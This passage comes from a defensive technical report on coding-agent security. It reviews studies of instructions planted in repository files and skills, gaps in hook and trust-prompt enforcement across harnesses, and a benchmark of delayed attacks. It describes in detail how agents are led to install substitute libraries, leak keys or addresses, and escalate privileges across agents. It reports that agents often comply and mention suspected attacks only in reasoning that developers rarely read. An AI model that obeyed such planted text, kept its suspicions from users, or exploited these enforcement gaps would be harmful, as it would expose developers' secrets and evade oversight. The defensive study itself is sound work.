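More capable agents can be easier to misdirect. Wang and colleagues compared models within OpenHands and found that the more capable ones were more likely to use the substitute library. They suggest that stronger models follow instruction files more faithfully. This helps a team when the file contains its own rules, but it also helps the stranger who planted an instruction there.

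The result for the newest model in these studies is more reassuring. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, and OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They planted files that presented leaving out safety checks as good engineering practice, and asked the agents to complete 36 pieces of C and C++ code. The changes in the share of secure results ranged from −8 to +6 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. The security outcome differed in 30 of 204 pairs of results with and without a planted file. The version without the file was the secure one in 15 of these pairs, and the version with it was the secure one in the other 15.

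This doesn't show that planted files have become harmless. Each agent completed each task only once under each condition, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The files also gave general style advice, which an agent can follow partially, and code can be insecure for many other reasons, whereas a named library is either in the code or not. It is quite possible that Sonnet 5.5 resists vague bad advice but would still install the library at Larkspur.

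The rank at which an agent loads the file also made no visible difference. Li and colleagues report that Claude Code loads it as user text and OpenCode loads it as system text. Neither agent showed a clear effect. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks, but it doesn't support the idea that rank determines the instruction's effect.

The agents differed more in what they told the developer. Claude Code mentioned the planted file in about two thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out some checks because CLAUDE.md asked it to, and warned that a malformed input could still cause a crash. OpenCode's two models mentioned the file mostly in their reasoning, which developers rarely read. Across the study, agents called the file an attack in their reasoning in 18 sessions, but mentioned the file in the final message in only four of those. Suspecting an attack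 didn't reliably protect the code either. In three of the 18 sessions, the agent wrote insecure code where it had written secure code without the file, and in two the reverse happened.

None of these studies covers the strongest models available in December 2026. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the best models of spring and summer 2026 usually refused openly malicious lines but often followed ones that looked like ordinary project decisions.

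### Who is responsible for what a repository asks

Claude Code and Copilot each have a trust prompt, which asks for the developer's approval before the harness uses settings or runs code from a newly opened repository. One view is that a developer who answers yes has accepted the repository, including its instruction files, so the harness is not at fault for what the agent then does on the repository's instructions. A vendor can reasonably argue this, because teams write instruction files for agents to follow and a harness has no way to determine which lines the team intended.

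Researchers doubt that developers can judge what they are accepting. Li and colleagues found that vendors often don't disclose which sources a harness loads, when it loads them or what role it gives them. They propose publishing a list of this information for every harness, like the component lists some software makers already provide. Liu and colleagues add that developers may not check long files from elsewhere line by line. They also cite flaws in Claude Code and Copilot that let an attacker's commands run before the trust prompt appeared.

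The vendor's case is weaker still because a Larkspur developer who trusted the repository in January could not have judged a line that a colleague merged in March. The person who answers the trust prompt is often not the person who accepts the pull request, and neither chose the role that the harness gives to AGENTS.md.

In practice, vendors accept part of the responsibility. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings of Li and colleagues, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released versions that reduce the risks. Gadgil and colleagues mention that researchers at Cisco had earlier used a malicious library to alter Claude Code's memory files, and that Anthropic blocked this method. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, calls agent security a shared responsibility of model developers, deployers and users in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices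 for AI Agents* (2026).

Shared responsibility is vague unless someone also settles who does what. The most workable division makes each party responsible for what it controls. The harness vendor should decide what role repository text gets and tell users about it, because only the vendor can do so. The team is responsible for what it merges. The developer who merely asks for invoices has the least control, yet a trust prompt leaves the decision to them.

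### Reviewing instruction files as code

Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to review these files as they review code, to keep changes to them visible, and to run security tests on what agents write. Following this advice would have given Larkspur its best chance of stopping the stranger. A team can require a particular person to approve any change to AGENTS.md, and can refuse contributions that mix such changes with other corrections. Reviewers should also read the change before they open the stranger's version of the project with an agent. A harness loads whatever copy of AGENTS.md is in the folder, so the line could take effect while the team is deciding whether to accept it.

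Review works less well when the planted line looks sensible, because a reviewer searching for sinister wording will miss a sentence about PDFs. It's more useful to check what the line would make an agent do, and to ask for a reason whenever it adds a new library, a new command or permission to skip a check. At Larkspur, this would have led somebody to look up the library and perhaps notice that it had one author and hardly any users.

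Automatic detectors aren't yet good enough to replace this. Wang and colleagues tested five of them on 100 harmless instruction files and 100 copies with planted text. One detector missed every planted text, and two others missed about half. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-5 as a judge, missed 20% but flagged 34% of the harmless files. PIShield had the best balance, missing 21% of the planted texts and flagging 11% of the harmless files.

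Even PIShield would raise enough false alarms to soon wear people out. If one file in a hundred were malicious, a scan of 10,000 files would catch 79 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 1,090 good ones, or roughly 14 false alarms for every malicious file caught. Detection is hard because detectors look for text that tells an agent what to do, and instruction files consist almost entirely of such text.

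### Giving repository text a lower rank

Harness makers could stop loading project files as system text, since nothing in a repository should outrank the developer using it. Codex and Claude Code already work without loading them that way. If a project file openly conflicted with the developer's instructions, the developer's instructions would then take priority. The change would do little about Larkspur's library, which doesn't conflict with anything the developer has said.

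Moving the files lower still, to the level of tool output, would make the model give less weight to the team's rules on secrets and dependencies as well as to the stranger's line, since they are all in the same file. A harness could instead let repository text restrict an agent but not give it new permissions. The rule about the secrets folder would still apply, but a line that waived approval for installations would not. The sentence about PDFs neither restricts nor permits anything, so the harness would still need some other way to deal with it.

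Written warnings to the model have similar limits. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* reports that a defence in the prompt substantially reduced how many malicious instructions agents saved to memory, but gave limited protection against those already stored. A clear rule elsewhere in the project may still help a model notice that something is wrong. When Opus 4.7 identified the credit card rule as an injection, one reason it gave was that the rule contradicted another file requiring neutrality between brands. Larkspur's "ask before adding a dependency" rule could help in the same way, if the model weighs it against the planted line instead of treating that line as the team's answer.

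### Limiting what the agent can do

Most harnesses now include a sandbox, but users often have to turn it on, according to Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off by default. The operating system enforces this sandbox's limits, so they apply even if the agent follows a planted instruction.

With suitable settings, a sandbox could stop Larkspur's library from reading the payment keys or sending them anywhere while the agent tests its work. But the agent's finished code then goes into the repository and onto the live server, where the library runs outside the sandbox with access to the real keys. A sandbox has the same limit against any planted instruction whose damage comes from the code the agent leaves behind.

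A person approving each command could catch the installation, but developers do this less often than they used to. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues let agents act without asking for approval. That may have seemed an unfair test before around August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode, in which Claude Code can act without stopping for approval each time, the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans (Willison, 2026). Even when approval is required, someone who approves dozens of commands an hour may approve a library with a plausible name without checking it.

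A narrower check would suit Larkspur better. In more than a third of Claude Code's NumPy tasks, the attack failed because the substitute wasn't installed and Claude didn't install it. Larkspur shouldn't rely on the model not to install a library. It could keep a list of approved libraries and have software block the installation of any others, both on developers' machines and when the shop goes live. The stranger's line could then stay in AGENTS.md for months without getting the library into the shop. The team already has a hook for the secrets folder and could write another for installations, but that hook would protect only the sessions in which the harness runs it.

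## One hook file run by different agents

Larkspur's team wrote its secrets hook for Claude Code. The hook is a script that does the blocking, plus an entry in the repository's .claude/settings.json file. The entry makes the harness run the script at the PreToolUse event, just before a tool call, and a filter limits this to calls to tools that run commands, search or open files.

Official advice conflicts on whether other harnesses can use such a file. GitHub's *Automating with Hooks* says hook files work in Copilot CLI, VS Code and Claude Code without modification, but Microsoft's *Configure agent hooks in Visual Studio Code* warns that a shared file location doesn't guarantee compatibility. GitHub is right that these harnesses accept the same event names, but Microsoft's warning is a better guide to how they handle the hooks after that.

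### Finding the hook

Claude Code reads the project's .claude/settings.json, along with settings from the developer's home directory and from administrators. Copilot CLI reads it too, according to GitHub, and VS Code's Copilot harness uses the same software as the CLI. Copilot's cloud agent reads only the files in .github/hooks. VS Code's older Local harness, which Microsoft is retiring, reads Claude's settings only if the developer turns on an option. Codex looks in a .codex folder, according to OpenAI's *Hooks* as of May 2026.

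A Larkspur developer who uses Codex or assigns a bug to Copilot on GitHub's website has no secrets hook unless the team also adds it to .codex and .github/hooks.

Copilot may also find the file but drop every hook in it. It does this if any hook in a settings file is invalid, whereas in .github/hooks it normally drops only the invalid one. Claude Code supports some kinds of hook that GitHub doesn't list for Copilot, including one that starts a second agent to investigate a call. If Larkspur added one of these to .claude/settings.json, Copilot would probably drop the secrets hook along with it. Copilot CLI prints a warning at startup when this happens.

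### What the script receives

Suppose an agent tries to run a command that prints the payment keys. In Claude Code, the tool that runs commands is called Bash. The harness compares this name with the filter, starts the script, and sends it structured text. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the tool_name field contains "Bash" and the tool_input field contains the command.

Copilot follows this format only if the event name starts with a capital letter. With `PreToolUse`, it uses Claude's field names and calls the tool `Bash`. With `preToolUse`, the spelling in Copilot's own examples, it names the fields `toolName` and `toolArgs` and calls the tool `bash`. If a colleague changes that letter for consistency, the script could look for a field that no longer exists.

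The agents also filter tool calls differently. Claude Code lets a pattern match part of a tool's name, so "^Web" covers both WebFetch and WebSearch. Copilot requires the pattern to match the whole name, so "^Web" covers neither. According to Microsoft's *Legacy Local hooks reference*, the Local harness ignores filters, so it runs the script before every tool call and passes it the harness's own tool names and arguments.

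Codex applies filters, but as of May 2026 its hooks covered only simple shell commands, file edits and calls to MCP tools. OpenAI calls the hooks a guardrail rather than a complete boundary, because Codex can often do the same work through another tool.

A script can also run without errors and still check nothing. Anthropic publishes an example that protects files such as .env, where developers often keep passwords. The script reads the file's path from a field called file_path and blocks the edit if the path is on a list. If the field is missing, the script uses an empty path, which matches nothing on the list, so it doesn't block the edit. Codex accepts the example's filter for running the hook on file edits, but sends the edit in a field called command. A team that copied Anthropic's example into .codex unchanged would have a hook that runs before every file edit and never blocks one.

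The example can fail this way in Claude Code too. It extracts the path with a small program called jq, so the path is empty on a computer without jq.

### Denials, crashes and timeouts

When a script finishes, it returns a number called an exit code. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure. All four harnesses block the tool call if the hook returns 2. If the hook returns 0, Claude Code still runs its usual permission checks on the call.

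Suppose a colleague makes a typo that crashes the script with exit code 1. Copilot blocks the call. Claude Code treats the crash as a fault in the hook, not as a decision, so it shows a notice in the transcript and lets the call go ahead if the usual permissions allow it. The Local harness also shows a warning and continues. OpenAI doesn't specify what Codex does, but the unofficial guide *Hook Gotchas* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex logs the error and runs the tool.

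Since version 2.1.295, a team can use a hook's onFailure setting to make Claude Code block the call when the hook crashes, times out or can't start. Without this setting, the result can differ between two Windows computers. Some failed hooks block the call if Claude Code can't find Git Bash, a program that runs Unix-style commands on Windows, so installing Git Bash can mean that the same crash no longer blocks the call.

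Copilot treats timeouts differently from crashes. If a hook script takes too long, Copilot stops it, shows a warning and falls back on its normal permissions, even if an administrator installed the hook. GitHub's reason is that a slow hook must not silently block work. Those permissions offer little protection in the cloud, where the agent already has permission to use every tool.

Copilot's default time limit is 30 seconds, while Claude Code and Codex allow 600. A script that takes a minute to check a call would therefore work in Claude Code but time out in Copilot, unless the team sets a longer limit.

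A hook can also return "ask", which lets the developer decide. When nobody is there to answer, Claude Code and Copilot deny the call. Codex doesn't support "ask" for this event, so it reports an error and continues with the call, even if the developer is at the keyboard. If Larkspur changed its hook from "deny" to "ask", Codex could open the secrets folder without the developer's approval.

The table summarises what each harness does with Larkspur's hook. "Continues" means that the hook doesn't stop the call, although other permissions still might.

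| | Claude Code | Copilot | VS Code's Local harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads .claude/settings.json | Yes | Yes in the CLI and VS Code; no in the cloud | Only with an extra setting | No; uses .codex |
| Event name and data | PreToolUse; tool_name and tool_input | The same under PreToolUse; toolName and toolArgs under preToolUse | PreToolUse; similar fields, but its own tool names and arguments | PreToolUse; similar fields, but different arguments for file edits |
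| Filters | Apply; patterns can match part of a name | Apply; patterns must match the whole name | Ignored | Apply, but hooks miss some tool calls |
| Exit code 2 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Crash with exit code 1 | Continues, unless onFailure is "block" | Blocks | Continues with a warning | Continues, according to Vaughan |
| Timeout | Continues, unless onFailure is "block" | Continues with a warning | Not specified | Continues, according to Vaughan |
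| "Ask" with nobody there | Blocks | Blocks | Not specified | Continues |

### Blocking too much and blocking nothing

A hook that blocks too much is annoying but easy to notice. If the script crashes in Copilot, the agent can't run any command that the filter covers, and somebody will probably complain within minutes. The danger is that a developer in a hurry might respond by using the Copilot CLI setting that turns off every hook in a repository except the administrator's, then forget to turn the hooks back on.

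Failures that block nothing are more dangerous, especially if they leave no trace. A crash in Claude Code or a timeout in Copilot produces a message, although nobody may read it if the agent is working overnight. No error message appears when the harness doesn't look for the hook file, the filter doesn't match the tool's name, or the script searches the wrong field and returns 0. Larkspur's team could then believe for months that the hook protects the payment keys.

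### One script for several harnesses

Larkspur can keep one script and register it separately for each harness. Copilot CLI would then find it in both .claude/settings.json and .github/hooks and might run it twice. The second run would take extra time but do no harm if the script only checks and blocks.

The script should return 2 whenever it finds a forbidden path, meets an error, or can't recognise the data it receives. Exit codes are also more portable than written decisions, because Claude Code reads "deny" from a nested field, while GitHub documents it at the top level for Copilot. To avoid Copilot's timeout, the script can set its own limit of, say, ten seconds and return 2 when that runs out. This will sometimes block harmless work, which is reasonable for a hook that protects payment keys but not for one that only tidies code.

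The team also needs to test the hook in every harness it uses. It could put a decoy file in the secrets folder, ask each agent to read it, then repeat the test with a hook script that crashes and one that runs too slowly. Microsoft points out that changing only the language model doesn't test a move between harnesses, and that seeing a hook in the editor doesn't prove it runs. Because harnesses change quickly, the team should repeat these tests after major updates.

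Even a hook that passes every test has gaps. If a developer types @ and a file's name in a message to Claude Code, the harness normally inserts the file without a tool call, so the hook doesn't run. Anthropic recommends a permission rule against reading the file, which covers this case. A command can also reach a folder without mentioning its name, so a simple text search for the name would miss it. Microsoft warns that hooks are no substitute for enforced permissions or a sandbox. Larkspur would be safer still if it moved the payment keys out of the repository.

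### A hook is code that runs on a developer's computer

Developers also risk running a hook that someone else wrote. A model might not follow a line that a stranger planted in AGENTS.md, but the harness runs a hook automatically. Anthropic warns that hooks run with the developer's full permissions, so they can read, change or delete anything the developer can.

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks that ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project.

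Trust prompts are meant to give developers a chance to refuse such code, but Claude Code's prompt had a bug, listed as CVE-2025-59536 in a public catalogue of security flaws. According to the advisory text in Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536*, a project's code could run before the developer had accepted the prompt. The developer only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. Anthropic fixed the bug and sent the fix to everyone with automatic updates. The fix restored the chance to refuse, but a developer who accepts the prompt can still run unsafe code.

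### What trust prompts cover

In an interactive session, Claude Code runs no hooks from settings files until the developer trusts the folder. Trusting it once approves all of the project's hooks. Claude Code normally picks up later changes to them automatically, so that approval also covers a malicious hook that someone merges months later.

Scripts often start Claude Code in a mode that runs without a person. This mode skips the trust prompt and treats the folder as trusted, so a repository's hooks can run on a computer whose owner has never accepted them. Anthropic advises developers to review the settings files first or to turn hooks off for that run. To turn them off, the developer has to pass an option when starting the run, because the project's settings can override the same option in the developer's own settings.

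In Codex, the developer first trusts the project and then reviews each hook, except those that an administrator has installed. Codex stores a fingerprint of each hook's definition and, if the definition changes, skips the hook until the developer approves the new one. This protects against a hook that somebody adds later, but Datadog found that the fingerprint doesn't cover the contents of the script that the hook runs. If a stranger changed Larkspur's script but not the hook's definition, Codex wouldn't require a new review.

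The second decision also has a drawback for protective hooks. A new employee at Larkspur who trusts the project but doesn't review the secrets hook will work without it. Codex prints a warning when hooks need review, so a skipped hook is easier to notice than a missing file, but the protection still depends on each developer reviewing the hook.

Gemini CLI gives the developer more information before they decide whether to trust a folder. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the prompt lists the project's skills and any settings that would override the developer's own. It also highlights dangerous settings, such as one that turns off the sandbox. If the developer doesn't trust the folder, Gemini CLI ignores the project's settings.

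Copilot CLI can also limit the damage after a developer has accepted. When its sandbox is on, hooks from the repository run inside it, under the same restrictions as the agent's commands. Administrators' hooks still run outside the sandbox.

Reviewing only the hooks isn't enough in any of these products, because other settings can also start programs. Datadog tested Codex 0.143.0 and Claude Code 2.1.185 and got both to run a repository's code without a hook, after the developer trusted the folder but before the first prompt. In Codex, Datadog used the settings for a local MCP server, which Codex starts automatically. In Claude Code, it used the project's environment settings, which affect the programs Claude Code starts.

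Codex's separate review is an improvement for hooks, but it could make developers too confident about everything else. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no passwords or keys.

### Keeping settings out of the agents' reach

The security researcher Johann Rehberger has shown that an attacker can get one coding agent to loosen another's settings, as Willison (2025) reported in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. The defence is to give no agent write access to any agent's settings. Stopping Claude Code from changing its own settings isn't enough if Codex can change them.

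Limiting each agent to the project folder solves only part of the problem. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in Manual mode can write only to the folder where it started and its subfolders. That protects the settings in the developer's home directory, but not .claude, .codex and .github/hooks, which are inside the project with the code that the agents are supposed to edit.

Larkspur could run its agents in a container, an isolated environment on the same computer, with these folders set to read-only. Only a person could then change a hook. The team could also ask an administrator to install the secrets hook outside the repository. On Mac and Linux, Copilot requires that the administrator account own such hook files and that no other account have permission to change them.

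The script needs the same protection as the settings. An agent that can edit the script can disable the check even if it can't edit the hook's entry. GitHub advises administrators not to let their hooks run scripts from the project folder.

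## One skill installed for several agents

Larkspur's team wants every agent to run the security skill's scan before finishing a change. The harness runs the secrets hook automatically, but the model decides on each task whether to open the skill.

### How an agent finds and runs a skill

Each harness looks for skills in particular folders. According to *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026), the documented folder for a project's skills is .claude/skills for Claude Code and .agents/skills for Codex and two open-source harnesses, OpenCode and Pi. If Larkspur commits its skill only to .claude/skills, Codex may never offer it to the model. The team can put a copy in each folder, but copies of a skill diverge as easily as copies of an instruction file. Someone might add a check for a new kind of security hole to only one copy, and the agents using the other copy would keep running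 the old scan.

The model sees only a skill's name and description until it chooses the skill, and then it reads SKILL.md. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that when an agent runs a skill's script, only the output enters the prompt, so the model can run a script without having read any of it.

In Claude Code, a developer can choose a skill by typing its name as a command, according to *Cortex* (2026). Otherwise, the model's choice depends heavily on a description of one or two sentences. An excellent scan described as "Quality helper" may never run. Lee and colleagues cite research which found that 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub repositories had no description for the model to choose by.

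Once the agent opens the skill, the harness's permissions determine what the script may do. A skill's author can list the tools it needs in an optional field called allowed-tools, but the skill specification doesn't require harnesses to enforce the list. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, Claude Code applies it when authorising tool calls, whereas Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, ignores it. Harnesses also have different defaults. Codex emphasises sandboxing and approvals, while Pi leaves permission prompts to add-ons. Larkspur's scan might therefore wait for approval in one agent and run immediately with the developer's full access in another.

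### How often agents open a relevant skill

*Skill Roulette* should eventually show how reliably agents make this choice. It is a registered report, meaning the researchers publish their method before collecting results, so it does not yet give the share of runs in which an agent opens the relevant skill.

Lee and colleagues will put the same skills in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, and run each harness with Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Two of the eight resulting agents, Claude in Codex and GPT in Claude Code, are unusual pairings that need an outside service to translate between the two companies' systems. In a typical run, the agent gets a fresh copy of a small web server project, one task and four skills, only one of which matches the task. The tasks cover building a feature, testing, code quality and security. Across 20,400 runs, the researchers will vary things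 such as the wording of the description, the number of skills in the project (up to 140) and whether the developer sounds in a hurry.

Testing each model in several harnesses matters because harnesses surround a skill's description with very different amounts of text. In a pilot, the researchers sent a three-word message from an empty project. Claude Code sent about 19,400 tokens to Sonnet 5.5 along with the message, and Pi sent about 2,300. Nobody yet knows whether the longer prompt makes Claude more likely to overlook a skill.

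Most conditions get ten runs per agent and task, so a comparison between two conditions will detect only differences of 40 percentage points or more. The researchers will also adjust the tasks and skills until they work in Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, which may favour that agent over the other seven.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running slightly older models on 87 tasks, three times each, with relevant skills installed. The instructions never mentioned which skills to use. The table shows how often an agent opened at least one of the relevant skills.

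| Model | In its maker's harness | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% (Codex) | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4% (Gemini CLI) | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 68.2% (Claude Code) | 74.3% |

The harness affects how often a model opens a skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened one in nine out of ten runs in Google's harness, but in barely half of its runs in OpenHands. A model doesn't always do best in its maker's harness, though. Opus 4.7, for example, did better in a different one.

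Suppose Larkspur's agents make 300 changes a year that need the security scan, 100 each with Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. At the rates in the middle column, Codex would skip the scan about once, Gemini CLI about 10 times and Claude Code about 32 times. Around 42 changes, or 14%, would go ahead without a scan. No error message would appear, because it is normal for an agent to leave a skill unopened.

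The chance that an agent opens every skill a change needs falls quickly as the number of skills grows. Lee and colleagues calculate that an agent with a 60% chance of opening each of four skills would open all four only about 13% of the time, if the choices are independent. At Claude Code's rate of 68.2%, it would open all four about 22% of the time.

Larkspur's real rates could well be lower than those in the table. Of the 87 tasks, 64 came with more than one skill, and opening any of them counted. The skills also contained knowledge that helped with the task, while a security scan is extra work that a request for PDF invoices doesn't mention. Newer models may do better. Lee and colleagues won't begin their main experiment until Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 has opened the right skill in 60 runs out of 60 for each kind of task. Yet even 60 out of 60 shows only, with 95% confidence, that the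 true rate is above 95%, so the agent could still miss nearly one scan in 20.

For ordinary tasks, it may not matter much if an agent fails to open a skill. Opus 4.7 in Claude Code completed 61.2% of the tasks in *SkillsBench*, and 63.9% in the runs where it opened a skill, so it often succeeded without one. A security skill, however, protects the project only when the agent invokes it. If the agent finishes the invoice feature without running the security scan, the feature may work correctly and still contain a vulnerability.

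The team could add a line to AGENTS.md telling agents to use the skill. Lee and colleagues plan to test instructions like this, but the line would be one more text rule that a model could ignore. It would be safer to run the same script automatically on every pull request, whichever agent wrote the change, so that the scan doesn't depend on the model's choice. An agent could still use the skill to interpret the results and repair the code.

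### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Larkspur's team wrote its own skill, but many teams install skills written by strangers. For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, leaving 31,132. Their detector, which searched the code for risky patterns and used language models to classify the text, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of the remaining skills.

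The researchers use "vulnerability" broadly to cover deliberately harmful code, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and risky habits such as asking for more access than the skill needs. A script counts if it installs a library without specifying an exact version, even if the author meant well. In a smaller sample, the detector flagged 67.4% of skills for security work, partly because a legitimate security tool does many of the things the detector looks for. The detector might well flag Larkspur's scanner too.

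When the researchers checked the detector against hand-assigned labels, 86.7% of its findings were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the false alarms and misses nearly cancel out, and the true share is about 27%. So the figure is probably a sound estimate of the share of skills with security weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how many skill authors intend harm.

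Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, tried to answer that question by running suspicious skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces, and an automated search of the code and instructions flagged 4,287. The researchers ran all of these in isolated containers stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what each one did. Of these, 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then independently compared each skill's behaviour with its documentation, and confirmed 157 as malicious because both thought deliberate abuse at least probable.

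That is about one skill in 630, compared with roughly one in four for vulnerabilities. Most of the gap comes from the definitions, though the two collections also differ. The earlier survey put 5.2% of its skills in a high-severity category, which its researchers thought strongly suggested malicious intent. That is more than 30 times the share that the later study confirmed as malicious. Fewer than 4% of the skills that the later study's search flagged turned out to be malicious, so a suspicious pattern is a good reason to read a skill but weak evidence that its author meant harm.

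The 157 confirmed cases are a minimum, because the researchers ran only the flagged skills, for no more than a minute at a time, and didn't look at private collections. A single actor was behind 54.1% of them, so the total could also change quickly when one person starts or stops publishing.

After Liu, Chen and colleagues reported the malicious skills, 93.6% of them were gone within 30 days. But taking down a listing doesn't remove copies already installed. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a skill that collected developers' keys throughout July 2026 and had more than 1.7 million recorded installations. The hosting sites removed it within twelve hours of hearing about it, but copies remained on users' machines and in other repositories. If a Larkspur developer had committed that skill, it would still be available to every agent that looks in its folder.

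### The same malicious skill in different agents

A malicious skill causes harm only if the agent follows it, and agents differ in how often they do. In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (August 2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues compared Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash with Qwen Code running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. They took 471 commands from a public library of known attacks and had six language models describe each one as routine project work, which produced 2,826 malicious skill files. The agents then had to build a small web app in a project containing one of these files. Both could act without approval.

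Gemini CLI accepted the harmful instruction in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%, depending on how the researchers counted borderline cases. They counted a run as a success for the attacker if the agent announced that it would run the command. They could confirm that the command ran in only one of 5,629 runs, which they attributed to the two-minute time limit and a restrictive sandbox. The percentages therefore measure how often the agents agreed, and the damage in practice could be lower.

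Caution explains little of Qwen Code's lower compliance rate. Of the runs where it didn't comply, it called the planted step unsafe in only 13%. In about half, it never mentioned the step, and in another tenth it skipped the step as irrelevant to the web app. Across both agents, explicit refusals on safety grounds made up 1.99% of all runs. Qwen Code's behaviour was also hard to score. Three language models judged the records and put its compliance rate at 22%, 72% and 95%, while a human reader's check supported a figure of about 71%.

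The experiment bypassed the usual way of choosing a skill, because the researchers told both agents to read the whole project and learn which skills were available. In ordinary use, an agent would first have to choose the malicious skill. That may be a weak barrier, since the attacker writes the description the model uses to choose. The comparison also can't show whether the model or the harness made the difference, because the researchers changed both at once.

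*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, June 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with malicious skills designed to make an agent send out a project's code or passwords. The average attack success rate was 33.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% for GPT-5.4. These averages aren't directly comparable because Sonnet's covers three attack methods and 120 runs, while GPT-5.4's covers six methods and 340 runs.

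One method worked against Sonnet in all 40 attempts. The three methods together succeeded 40 times, so the other two must have failed every time. Adding three more failed methods, with 40 attempts each, would have halved the average success rate without making Sonnet any safer. The most successful method against GPT-5.4 worked in 79 of 100 attempts. A real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work, so for Larkspur the 100% success rate of the best method against Sonnet matters more than the 33.3% average.

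The same two models resisted all 140 valid attempts to mislead them through web pages in a multi-step task. Saban suggests that labs have trained their models more thoroughly against attacks on web browsing, which researchers have studied more. If so, a team deciding whether to install a skill can learn little from a lab's good results against prompt injection in a browser.

### Remedies that carry over between agents

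All of these models are older than the strongest ones of December 2026, which may refuse more often. But Larkspur's developers use whichever agent they like, including older and cheaper ones, so the team needs protection that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

A team can start by pinning every outside skill, which means keeping a copy that changes only when the team decides to update it. If that copy is in the repository, Claude Code and Codex can get the same text, and the skill's original author can't change it from outside. This closes a gap in how people approve skills today. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, a user approves a skill once, and the approval carries over to any later version. They propose tying approval to a fingerprint of the skill's contents, as Codex does for hook definitions.

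A skill's fingerprint should cover its scripts as well as SKILL.md, and the team should pin the libraries those scripts use. No fingerprint covers the web pages that a skill instructs the agent to consult, so skills that contain all their own instructions are better. The drawback of pinning is that security fixes no longer arrive automatically.

Someone also has to read the skill, including its scripts, before the team pins it. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill that supposedly made GIF images. Its script downloaded ransomware and encrypted the user's files, but returned harmless output to the agent, so the model had no chance to notice. A person who read the script might have wondered why a GIF tool needed to download a program. Scanners can help with reviews, but *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them and found that even the best one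 designed for skills did far worse on harmful instructions than on harmful code.

Skills that agents write need the same review. In *SkillsBench*, task completion rates were 8 to 12 percentage points lower for agents that wrote their own skills than for agents with no skills. One of these skills gave the wrong unit of measurement, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. In a shared repository, any other agent that opened the skill could repeat the mistake.

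A digital signature shows who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, and any harness could check the signature. Li, Wu and colleagues think skills could be signed without changing the format, and that signing would make it harder to pass off a skill as the work of a well-known publisher. A signature can't show that a skill is safe, because a reputable publisher can be careless and a thief who steals the publisher's signing key can sign anything.

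Separate permissions for each skill would limit the damage when a bad skill gets through review. Larkspur's scanner has to read code and report what it finds, but it doesn't need the network or the secrets folder. If every harness enforced those limits, even a malicious version of the scanner couldn't send out the payment keys. Per-skill permissions are probably the most valuable remedy for a team with several agents, and the furthest from being available. The specification would have to make a skill's declared permissions binding, every harness would have to apply them, and authors would have to list what their skills need. Some skills, such as those that convert documents anywhere in a project, would still need broad access.

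Until then, Larkspur can run the scanner's script in a separate container with no network access and a read-only copy of the code that omits the secrets folder. The container works the same way for every agent, but it confines only the script. Each agent still follows the instructions in SKILL.md with whatever permissions its own harness gives it.

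## One set of attacks run on seven agents

An instruction hidden in a skill or an instruction file may do nothing for weeks, until an ordinary request triggers it. *HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of delayed harm. It tests seven agents, each a harness with one model, and then five more models in Claude Code.

### The five parts of a delayed attack

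HarnessSafe breaks every attack into five parts. At Larkspur, one could go like this:

- **Entry:** While updating delivery prices, an agent reads a supplier's web page that contains an instruction to send customers' addresses to an outside server.
- **Carrier:** The agent copies the instruction into a report template in the repository.
- **Boundary:** The session ends, and a new one starts the next day without the old conversation.
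- **Trigger:** A developer asks for the monthly sales report, which uses the template.
- **Violation:** The agent sends the addresses to the outside server.

The trigger has to be innocent, so the developer's request can't repeat the harmful instruction or authorise the harmful act. The violation has to leave evidence, such as a changed file or a message that arrives at a server the researchers control. An agent's announcement that it will comply doesn't count, although it did in the earlier test of malicious skill files.

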